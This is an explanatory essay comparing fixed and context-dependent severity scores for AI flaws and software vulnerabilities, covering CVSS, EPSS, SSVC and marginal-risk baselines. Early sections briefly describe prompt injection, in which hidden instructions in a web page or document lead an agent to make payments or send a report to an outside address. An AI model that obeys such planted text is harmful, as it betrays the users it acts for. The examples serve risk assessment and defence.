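# Should AI risk severity scores be fixed labels or depend on context?

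## What does a severity score measure, and what can change it?

A severity score rates how bad the harm from something would be. Software companies have long scored security flaws this way. AI developers, regulators and security teams now assign severity scores, along with broader risk levels, to what AI models can do, how they behave, flaws in products that use them and the incidents that follow. These scores are usually set once, but the harm depends on where the system runs, who uses it, what it can reach and what an attacker could already do without it. So people who work on these schemes disagree about whether a rating should stay the same everywhere or be recalculated for each setting. People in software security have argued about this for about twenty years, mostly over the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10.

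In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a language model follows them when it reads the page while working for a user. In a chatbot that only answers questions, the attacker gets a wrong or silly answer. If the same model is used in an agent (a model with tools that act for the user) that can make payments, the attacker gets money.

Microsoft's published severity table rates AI flaws by what the attacker achieves. Prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click something first. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft lists the effect but gives it no severity rating. The payments agent would probably get one of the top two ratings, and the chatbot would get none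 if it holds nobody else's data.

The click is a little odd as a factor in a severity rating, because the attacker steals the same data with or without it. Requiring a click makes the attack harder to carry out, which affects how likely the harm is but not how bad it is. Microsoft tells readers that it also considers ease of exploitation. A "severity" rating can therefore include a fair amount of likelihood, and any argument about whether severity depends on context has to begin by separating the two.

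### Hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) criticizes writers on AI for using "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, since the terms mean different things in safety engineering. A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone is near it. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Exposure is the people and things a hazard could reach. The UN's disaster risk glossary, *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (UNDRR, 2017), suggests measuring exposure by the number of people or the types of assets in an area. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm in a stated setting and period.

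For the payments agent, the hazard is the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it was only meant to read. The exposure is the accounts it can draw on and the untrusted pages it opens. Severity is the money lost in a successful attack. Risk also depends on the chance of such an attack over a given period, such as a year.

Cancer research has the best-known example of people confusing these. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, puts processed meat in Group 1, its top category, together with tobacco and asbestos. Many readers took this to mean that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that the categories give the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer, and that they do not measure how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure. The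 gap inside Group 1 is very large. In Newsweek's *Two Numbers* (2015), Bernard Stewart, who chaired IARC's working group on meat, compared a 50-fold increase in lung cancer risk from a lifetime of smoking a pack a day with worst cases for meat that "rarely reach more than twofold". (Those multipliers apply to different cancers, so one cannot simply divide them, but nobody would call the two risks similar.)

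IARC has tried to make this plainer by renaming its series. The *Preamble* (2019), IARC's guide to its methods, records that the title changed that year from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards". IARC also has a good reason to name hazards even where current exposure makes the risk very low. New uses or unforeseen exposures could raise the risk, as IARC explained in an earlier version of the guide. This is probably the best argument for a fixed label on an AI model too, because the label records what the model could do to people who are not using it yet.

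OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection first among the security problems of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third time in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few incidents have been recorded. The ranking may still be right, since incidents can go unrecorded and attackers can be slow to start, but a high rank doesn't show that a problem occurs often.

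Even whether something counts as a hazard may depend on context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the safety arguments that developers make for advanced models, considers the familiar worry that a developer gives a system the wrong goal. It asks whether this is a hazard in any system, or only in one that is also superintelligent and scheming. The answer determines whether a behaviour can be labelled a hazard without specifying the system.

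Likelihood can mislead because it depends on the unit used to measure it. The EU AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much that definition leaves open. Suppose that one conversation in a million with a chatbot hurts somebody. That probability is tiny per conversation, but over a year with ten million conversations, the company should expect about ten people to be harmed, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9%. Both descriptions are correct, and a company that wants a low rating will prefer the per-conversation figure.

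"Combination" is no clearer, because probability and severity can be combined in several ways. The obvious reading is expected risk, which multiplies each possible harm's probability by its severity and adds the results. Gasiola and colleagues object that a very severe but very unlikely harm can then be rated as minimal. A regulator could instead assess severity first and estimate probability only for systems above some cutoff, or assess probability first and then severity. The choice of method can change which system gets priority, even when the systems themselves stay the same. Suppose one system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a harm scored at 1,000 points (expected risk 0.1), and another has a 50% chance of causing a harm scored at one point (expected risk 0.5). Expected risk ranks the second system higher. A severity cutoff of 100 points selects only the first, and a probability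 cutoff of 10% selects only the second.

Older industries have written rules that specify the harm, the setting and the period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. These thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but, like Group 1, they don't state how likely the harm is.

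### Fixed labels and contextual ratings

A severity score rates something, x, which may be a flaw, a behaviour, a model or an incident. A fixed label is a number or grade, s(x), that depends only on x. A contextual rating is s(x, deployment, date, baseline), where "deployment" covers the users, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and surroundings of the system in use, and "baseline" is what a person could already do without x.

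The extra terms affect the score in different ways. Deployment can change every part of it, including severity in the strict sense, because an agent without access to money cannot lose any. The date mostly changes likelihood, for instance when someone publishes a working attack. Changing the baseline doesn't change the total risk, only how much of it we attribute to x.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a safety engineering paper, expresses the deployment part as a formula. The risk of using a model is its expected impact across scenarios, with each scenario weighted by its probability. The same model's risk therefore changes when the mix of scenarios changes.

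This sometimes matters even if a team only wants to know what to fix first. Suppose a company runs a model in two products and has two findings about it. The first, that hidden text can steer the model, has a fixed label of 8 out of 10. The second, that the model sometimes leaks other users' text, has a 5. All the figures here are invented, and the amounts are expected losses per year.

| | Hidden text steers the model | Model leaks other users' text |
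|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | 8 | 5 |
| Help-desk chatbot with many users and no tools | 40 attacks × $50 = $2,000 | 4 leaks × $5,000 = $20,000 |
| Payments agent with a single user | 2 attacks × $30,000 = $60,000 | No other users, so $0 |

A team that follows the labels fixes the steering flaw first in both products, which is right for the payments agent but wrong by a factor of ten for the help desk.

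The order flips because context affects the two findings differently. If a safer deployment halved every risk in a product, the labels would give the wrong amounts but still rank the flaws within that product correctly. But security teams usually have to rank flaws across several products. Suppose that being on an isolated test machine cuts every risk to a tenth. A flaw labelled 8 on that machine then scores 0.8, so a flaw labelled 5 on a live system should come first, even though the labels would rank the two flaws correctly if both were on the same machine. Defenders of fixed labels can fairly reply that a rough order available today is better than an exact one that nobody has time to compute. Whether it is better depends on how often such reversals happen in practice, which worked examples cannot show.

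### Three ways a label fails

A label can be wrong for a deployment from the first day, as with the chatbot and the payments agent, and general-purpose models make this almost unavoidable. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess such a model's risk without a defined operating envelope (the conditions in which a system should work properly), because the model has too many possible applications. Sometimes even what counts as an attack depends on the deployment. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line telling the reader to send a completed report to some address. An agent that obeys the line is doing its job if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but has fallen for a prompt injection if the user asked for a summary.

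A severity label that was right when assigned can become wrong if the developer gives the model new tools, a customer retrains it, or its inputs drift away from those in the original tests. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* notes that drift can invalidate the initial assessment and change which of several models is safest. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written for models whose parameters anyone can download, tells developers to retest the affected parts after any material change in training, architecture, tools or release mode, rather than rely on earlier results.

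The third failure occurs when the baseline changes, even if the model, its deployment and its users all stay the same. For example, under its rules, Microsoft investigates model output about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm if the output demonstrates information "not readily available publicly". If somebody posted that information on an open website, the same output would no longer meet that description.

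Many AI developers now reason this way about whole models when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. To calculate it, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, case studies and expert review to estimate each step of a harmful scenario without language models, then estimates how much the models add. No such baseline exists for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system. The method is sensible, but it leaves open which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that already contains the most risk-enabling models available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean.

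The choice of baseline can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 2% chance of success each year without AI, and five successive models each add one percentage point. A developer that compares each model with the one before it will report a one-point increase each time, even though the fifth model brings the chance of success to 7%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The choice of baseline can also affect safeguards. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies let them lower their protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

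The remedy depends on why the score is misleading. If a label was never right for a deployment, someone who knows the deployment has to supply the missing facts. If the world has changed, the label needs a date and a list of events that trigger a new assessment. A moving baseline is harder to handle because marginal risk is measured against it, so even timely updates with accurate data hide the growing risk. In that case, it seems safer to report absolute risk alongside marginal risk and to record a fixed baseline in writing.

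### Who uses the scores

Security teams use severity scores for triage, which means deciding which reports to handle first, and Microsoft's table exists for this purpose. For triage, scores mainly need to put reports in the right order and be detailed enough to tell them apart. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) compares two attacks that a standard test would record as successes. In one, the agent saves the attacker's note to a file that only the agent can read. In the other, it gives an outsider standing access to a sensitive document. A team that sees only "succeeded" for both can't tell which to handle first. Grades can also determine whether researchers get paid. For a bug-hunting event in early 2026, Microsoft offered $250 to $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistant, and only those graded Critical or Important qualified. When grades are used this way, outside researchers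 need to be able to predict them before doing the work.

Other organisations want to know which risks to focus on over a period of years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that companies and governments carry on as they do now and add no further AI-specific protections. Stating the scenario makes the ratings much easier to interpret, although two experts who answered 4 may have imagined the harm happening in different ways.

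A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a severity rating before most deployments exist. It cannot wait to see whether someone connects the model to a bank account, and it cannot take back the model's parameters once it publishes them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies sort systems into categories of expected harm and specify in advance which safeguards apply to each category. Such a tier has to be a forecast across many possible uses, and it has to stay fixed long enough to bind the company that set it.

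Legal duties make stability even more important, because firms need to know what the law requires and regulators need to be able to check compliance. They also give companies a reason to want a low score. The EU's AI Act attaches heavier duties to higher risk levels, and it lets providers of some listed systems avoid the high-risk level by judging that their own system poses no significant risk. Contextual ratings add opportunities for manipulation, because an interested party can misrepresent each fact the rating depends on. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider could, for example, collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

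Public comparison requires testing every model under the same conditions, but no set of conditions is neutral. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, graded 18 models on 19 public benchmarks, with higher scores for safer models. When they counted each test item's worst result instead of averaging, scores fell by 14 to 37 points and some models changed rank. Their dashboard also lets readers choose how much a model's general capability counts against it. Under their formula, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 70 ranks above one with 60 and 30 if capability has no weight, but falls behind it, 49 to 65, if capability has half the weight.

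Emmerson and colleagues then asked 21 people to explore the dashboard. Twenty reported understanding what the score meant, but only ten reported understanding what it did not represent. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, so actual understanding could well be lower.

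## How does CVSS score a software flaw?

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports teams that respond to computer security incidents. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, but *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes version 3.1 as still the most widely accepted, so its formulas are more useful to know.

To score a flaw, an analyst answers a set of multiple-choice questions, which CVSS calls metrics, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 are Low. The metrics come in three groups.

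The base metrics describe the flaw itself, and FIRST treats them as constant over time and across users. Four measure how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to act, such as by opening a file. Three measure how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The last, Scope, records whether the damage can spread past the security boundary of the flawed component. The software's maker usually scores these metrics, assuming a reasonable worst case across deployments.

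The temporal metrics change over time. They record whether working attack code exists, whether there is a fix, and how confident people are that the flaw is real. In version 3.1, vendors and security analysts generally supply these too.

The environmental metrics are for the organisation that runs the software. It can replace the value of any base metric with one that fits its own systems, and it can rate how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability there would harm it.

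CVSS therefore has metric groups for the flaw, the date and the deployment, but none for the baseline. The base metrics still partly account for the baseline, because analysts count only what the attacker gains. If an attacker needs permission to read the files before the attack and can also change them afterwards, the analyst scores the loss of integrity and leaves confidentiality at None.

### The version 3.1 formulas

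Each answer has a fixed number attached to it:

| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent network 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
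| Requirement for each of those three (CR, IR, AR) | High 1.5, Medium 1, Low 0.5 |

If the damage stays inside the security boundary, the base score follows from four lines:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

(A flaw with no impact scores 0 however easy it is to exploit. If the damage crosses the boundary, Impact becomes 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, the analyst multiplies the final sum by 1.08 before capping it, and the values for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5.)

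The temporal score multiplies the base score by three factors, none of them above 1, and rounds up again. The environmental score runs the same calculation with the organisation's own answers and multiplies each loss by its requirement, so that C becomes CR × C and so on. FIRST caps the resulting ISS at 0.915. The temporal factors then apply to the environmental score as well. (The boundary-crossing version of the environmental formula has slightly different constants.)

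For example, a flaw might let anyone on the internet take complete control of a system without special conditions, a login or help from a user. ISS is 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915, so Impact is 5.873. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The total is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8, a Critical rating.

Now suppose a company runs the software on a machine that does nothing important, and attackers can exploit the flaw only if they already have access to that machine. The company changes the attack vector to Local and sets all three requirements to Low. Each loss falls from 0.56 to 0.28, and ISS falls to 1 − 0.72³ = 0.627.

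| | Impact | Exploitability | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 5.873 | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Local access only | 5.873 | 2.515 | 8.388 | 8.4 (High) |
| Low requirements only | 4.024 | 3.887 | 7.911 | 8.0 (High) |
| Both changes | 4.024 | 2.515 | 6.539 | 6.6 (Medium) |

Either fact alone lowers the flaw by one severity band, and together they lower it by two. The access restriction mostly affects likelihood, as the click does in Microsoft's table. FIRST says it scores network attacks higher because more people could carry them out.

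Context can also raise a score. A flaw identical to the first, except that the attacker needs administrator rights, has a base score of 7.2. FIRST gives the example of a workplace where a function that normally needs high privileges is open to everyone. That workplace would change the privileges required to None, which raises the score to 9.8. A company with the first flaw on an unimportant machine and the second on a machine where everyone has those privileges should therefore rank the second flaw higher, even though its base score is lower.

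The formula has less room to raise a score that is already high. A hospital that sets all three requirements to High for the first flaw still gets 9.8, because the formula caps ISS. The temporal factors don't change the score much either. If nobody has written attack code and the vendor has issued an official fix, the score becomes 9.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, which rounds up to 8.5 and is rated High.

The formula's constants are less scientific than they look. FIRST's working group assigned metrics and a severity band to real flaws, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched the bands. The group accepted errors of up to half a point. The scores reflect expert opinion about which flaws are worse, so a 9.8 doesn't mean a flaw is about 50% worse than a 6.6.

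### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) still bases scores on expert opinion but no longer fits that opinion to a formula. The working group sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare a representative of each. It used the comparisons to rank the groups, and set the boundaries between severity bands to stay compatible with version 3. An analyst now looks up the score of the flaw's group and adjusts it slightly for the flaw's position within the group.

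FIRST also renamed the temporal metrics "threat" metrics and cut them to one, which records whether attackers have used the flaw, whether demonstration code is public, or neither. Consumers of the score are now responsible for filling in this metric and the environmental ones. If they leave the threat metric blank, the score is calculated as if attacks were already happening. Security requirements left blank in the environmental metrics count as High, where version 3.1 counted them as Medium.

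Making each consumer responsible for the threat metric seems a little wasteful. Whether attackers are using a flaw is mostly the same for everybody, so one organisation could look it up and publish it, whereas only the owner of a machine knows what the machine does. FIRST recommends that consumers automate the step using threat intelligence services. EPSS takes the centralised approach by publishing a daily estimate of the chance that a flaw will be exploited.

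The most visible change is to the names. A score from the base metrics alone is now called CVSS-B. Adding the threat metric makes it CVSS-BT, adding environmental metrics makes it CVSS-BE, and using all three groups makes it CVSS-BTE. FIRST wants the name to appear wherever the number does, because a reader can't tell from "9.8" alone whether anyone has looked at a particular deployment.

Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which don't affect the score. A vendor can use them to report, for example, whether attackers could automate the attack or whether the system recovers by itself. A vendor can also flag possible injury to people this way, but injury affects the score only if the organisation running the system enters it as an environmental metric. This is sensible, since the same controller might run a fountain or a ventilator, but it means that a CVSS-B score leaves out injury,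 which is the worst effect some flaws can have.

### Why the base score became the label

Most people who look up a flaw see only its base score. The best-known source is the National Vulnerability Database, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists CVEs, which are publicly catalogued flaws with their own identifiers. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that the database rates only the base metrics and offers a calculator for adding the rest. It also warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". When a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NIST assumes the worst and scores it 10.0, so a top score can also mean that little is publicly known about the flaw.

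The work is divided this way because NIST cannot know what every company keeps on every server. But users then have to repeat their part for each system and keep it up to date. If a company has 2,000 relevant flaws a year on three kinds of machine, and each assessment takes five minutes, the assessments take 500 hours a year. The company can use the published score without doing any of this work. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* warns that skipping the later stages may lead to poor priorities, but the base score looks finished without them because it has a decimal point and a colour-coded word next to it.

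The best figure on how many people adjust the base score comes from *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 196 people who rate flaws with CVSS. Only 55% used the temporal or environmental scores at work, though 70% wanted to adapt the base score with at least one of them. The survey counted people, several of whom may share an employer, so it cannot give a rate for organisations. The share of flaws that get a full contextual score is likely to be well below 55%, because somebody who adjusts one score a month would presumably still count as a user, and because the survey recruited volunteers through security mailing lists, Reddit and the technology press, who are probably keener on CVSS than average.

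### Do different raters give the same score?

A fixed label ignores context but is supposed to be consistent, and Wunder and colleagues tested whether it is. In the winter of 2020/21, they randomly split their participants into two groups and gave each group four real flaws to score under CVSS version 3.1, in random order. They chose common types of flaw and focused on attack vector, user interaction and Scope, three metrics that experienced raters had told them caused arguments. Where FIRST's documentation covered a similar case, they treated its answer as correct.

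The raters disagreed a lot. For example, an attacker could exploit a flaw in Adobe Acrobat by getting someone to open a malicious PDF. This could be considered a network attack, because the file probably arrives by email, or a local one, because the faulty program runs on the victim's computer. About 60% of raters chose local, which is FIRST's answer, and 40% chose network. For a similar flaw in the Chrome browser, FIRST's answer is network, but about 30% chose local.

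Another flaw allowed stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs in every visitor's browser. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, and 58% of raters agreed. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, came out at 0.02. Raters did about as badly on scope, splitting roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers examined it. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

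Disagreement between raters matters more for some flaws than for others. With FIRST's answers, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8. A rater who chooses network as the attack vector and decides that the damage crosses the security boundary gets 9.6, which raises the rating from High to Critical. For the stored scripting flaw, the same kind of disagreement produces scores from 4.6 to 6.4, all of them Medium. A rater who gets both user interaction and Scope wrong still arrives at the official score of 5.4, because the errors cancel out.

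Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. Of these participants, 68% put at least one original flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. The changes look like noise, since 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters had not become stricter or more lenient as a group. Some of the changes may be small, because moving from 6.9 to 7.0 is enough to change the band.

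These figures probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary work. The researchers picked metrics they expected to cause problems, and participants had only a short description of each flaw, whereas working analysts often know the flaw well. Most workplaces also review scores in some way, and only 6% of participants had scores that no colleague ever checked. However, years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Consulting the documentation during scoring improved it, but about 30% of participants had never read the documentation.

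The survey may also have missed some disagreement because it wasn't designed to test the metrics that depend most on context. Wunder and colleagues avoided testing these because explaining the context would have made the survey too long. Participants still had to fill them in, and they complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge the impact metrics, compared with 20 complaints for the three metrics under study. One rater in the preliminary survey could not tell which data was at stake. FIRST defines the impact metrics as constant properties of the flaw, but the people scoring them evidently wanted to know about the deployment.

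Version 4.0 addresses some of these problems. It replaces Scope with separate scores for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. It also splits user interaction into passive and active, and lists most stored cross-site scripting as an example of passive interaction. These clearer metrics should help, but the survey was done too early to test them.

These findings don't show that contextual ratings are more consistent. The study did not test environmental scores, which require more judgements from more people. A published base score at least gives everyone the same number, even if the analyst who chose it might have scored the flaw differently nine months later.

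### NIST's change of April 2026

For years, NIST gave every CVE its own severity score, even when the organisation that submitted the flaw had already provided one. It ended this practice on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST analysed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but was still falling behind.

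NIST now gives priority to three kinds of flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026): those in the KEV catalogue, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have already exploited; those in software that the federal government uses; and those in software that Executive Order 14028 defines as critical. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST aims to analyse flaws in the KEV catalogue within one business day. All other flaws still appear in the database, but with the status "Lowest Priority", and anyone who wants an analysis has to request one by email. NIST also moved its backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

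NIST now uses context to decide which flaws to prioritize, and much of that context concerns the US government. NIST could take a long time to review a flaw in software used mostly by foreign hospitals, unless attackers exploit the flaw or someone asks for a review. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

Now that second scores are no longer routine, many flaws will have only the submitter's rating. The submitter is often the vendor, which knows the product best but might prefer a lower score. Raters differ so much that a second score was never a reliable correction, but it did let readers see when two analysts disagreed.

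NIST has also stopped re-analysing every CVE whose record changes. It now re-analyses a CVE only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis. This is a reasonable rule for a fixed label, since most edits to a record presumably don't alter the severity, but it relies on somebody noticing the edits that do.

In August, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NIST wanted to adapt its National Vulnerability Database to AI-powered vulnerability research. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's CVE disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November. If NIST repeated its record output of 2025, it would analyse about two-fifths of them.

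## Do scores that follow events or deployments work better than CVSS?

The CVSS base score that most people see is the same for every machine and doesn't change when attackers start using a flaw. Two newer systems address this differently. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) follows events, so its forecast for a flaw can change every day, but every organisation gets the same number. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) also takes events into account, and adds questions about the organisation that runs the software.

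It helps to test these two kinds of context separately, because the second costs every organisation some work of its own.

### How EPSS makes a forecast

EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the non-profit behind CVSS, hosts the group that develops EPSS. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the third version works.

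It starts with a record of attempted attacks. Four security organisations share data from sensors around the world, and the developers note, for each flaw and each day, whether any sensor detected an attempt to exploit it. An attempt counts even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors detected attempts against 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all published flaws.

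The developers then collect 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, its vendor, whether attack code is public and how often people mention it on Twitter. These facts include the flaw's CVSS base metric values, so EPSS partly builds on CVSS. A machine-learning program uses the facts to build a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts the flaws with questions such as "is attack code public?", then adjusts the forecasts to correct the earlier trees' errors. The sum of the trees' outputs gives a probability.

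The first version of EPSS used only 16 facts about a flaw, fit in a spreadsheet, and forecast attacks over the first year after the flaw's publication. Users told the developers that a year was too long, because they decide what to patch one cycle at a time. The second version switched to 30 days and moved the calculation to a central service. The central service made daily updates possible, but EPSS could no longer score a flaw without a public CVE.

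An EPSS score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the sensors will record an attempt to exploit the flaw somewhere, not a 30% chance that a particular company will be attacked. The score doesn't account for an organisation's defences or estimate damage, so a flaw that crashes a printer and a flaw that opens a payroll database could both score 0.3.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining EPSS scores to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of the flaws on a given computer. For ten flaws at 5% each, treated as independent, the result is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But this is the chance that someone will attack at least one of those flaws anywhere, and the chance for that computer could be far lower.

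### How much patching does EPSS save?

Companies can't patch every flaw. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies, which fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. A useful score should therefore rank the flaws that attackers will use near the top.

To test this, Jacobs and colleagues scored every published flaw as of 1 December 2022 and waited to see which ones attackers tried over the next 30 days. They compared several simple rules for choosing what to patch:

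| Rule | Share of all flaws to patch | Share of attacked flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS 0.088 or higher | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, for the same amount of work | about 15% | 90.4% |
| Listed in the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% |

A company that patched 58.1% of flaws at random would expect to cover 58.1% of the attacked ones. Patching everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher therefore did about 1.4 times as well as chance. The EPSS rule did about 11 times as well.

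In an older study, Allodi and Massacci (2014) used a case-control design from medicine to compare flaws that attackers had exploited with otherwise similar flaws that they hadn't. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high CVSS score is no better than picking flaws at random. Publicly available attack code was a better guide, and attack tools sold on black markets were better still. The later figures suggest that CVSS beats chance, but not by enough to justify patching more than half of all flaws.

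The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept the KEV catalogue of exploited flaws since 2021. The catalogue includes only 5.9% of the flaws that EPSS's sensors recorded attempts to exploit, so a flaw's absence from it is weak evidence that attackers are leaving it alone. The figure doesn't mean that the catalogue misses 94% of serious attacks, because the sensors also count failed attempts and can't distinguish criminals from researchers.

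EPSS scores also have to work as probabilities. If 100 flaws each score 0.2, attackers should try to exploit about 20 of them. Jacobs and colleagues plotted forecasts against results and found a close match. They also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. That score is good, but less impressive than it looks, because low Brier scores are easy to get when events are rare. About 4% of flaws had recorded attempts that month, so forecasting 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. EPSS cut that error by more than half.

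Two more versions have come out since. Empirical Security now supports the model, and its *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that using version 4 could cover about three-quarters of attacked flaws by patching 6% of all flaws, while a CVSS cutoff of 7.0 would require patching 50.7%. The company also says that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years, so even a score that updates daily can lose accuracy if its model isn't retrained.

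Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks attacked flaws above the rest, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.025. Version 3 scored 0.779 in 2022 on what seems to be the same measure, but it had a different set of attacks to predict. Version 4 widened the definition of an attack to include malware and detections on individual computers, so the lower scores since then don't show that EPSS has got worse.

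EPSS's developers produced all these figures. A more basic problem is that the same sensors supply both the training data and the test results. These sensors mostly detect known attacks made over the internet, and Jacobs and colleagues admit that they are less suited to industrial controls and medical devices. If attackers target equipment that no sensor monitors, EPSS will rate such attacks as unlikely, and the test will count those ratings as correct.

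### How SSVC reaches a decision

Carnegie Mellon University released SSVC in 2019. An analyst answers a few questions and follows a decision tree to an action, rather than a number. SSVC has separate trees for companies that write software, organisations that run it and bodies that coordinate warnings.

CISA's version has four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no sign of it, public attack code, or evidence of real attacks?
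- **Automatable:** can attackers reliably automate the steps from finding a target to breaking in?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker get partial or total control of the software?
- **Mission and well-being:** how much do the organisation's essential work and people's safety depend on the system (low, medium or high)?

The answer to the exploitation question changes over time, and the answer to the last question depends on the organisation. The four results are Track (patch on the normal schedule), Track* (the same, but watch more closely), Attend (patch sooner and tell a supervisor) and Act (patch as soon as possible and involve leadership).

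There are only 36 combinations of answers, so an analyst can explain any result by listing four facts. That is much harder with 1,477 variables. But with so few combinations, hundreds of flaws can end up with the same label.

### Four scores for 600 Microsoft flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) used CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index to rate 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The Exploitability Index, a research system separate from Microsoft's index of the same name, applies a neural network to a flaw's description, then adjusts for how often attackers have exploited the same product. SSVC depends on the organisation, so the researchers calculated three versions, with the mission question set to low, medium and high. EPSS had no score yet for 142 of the flaws.

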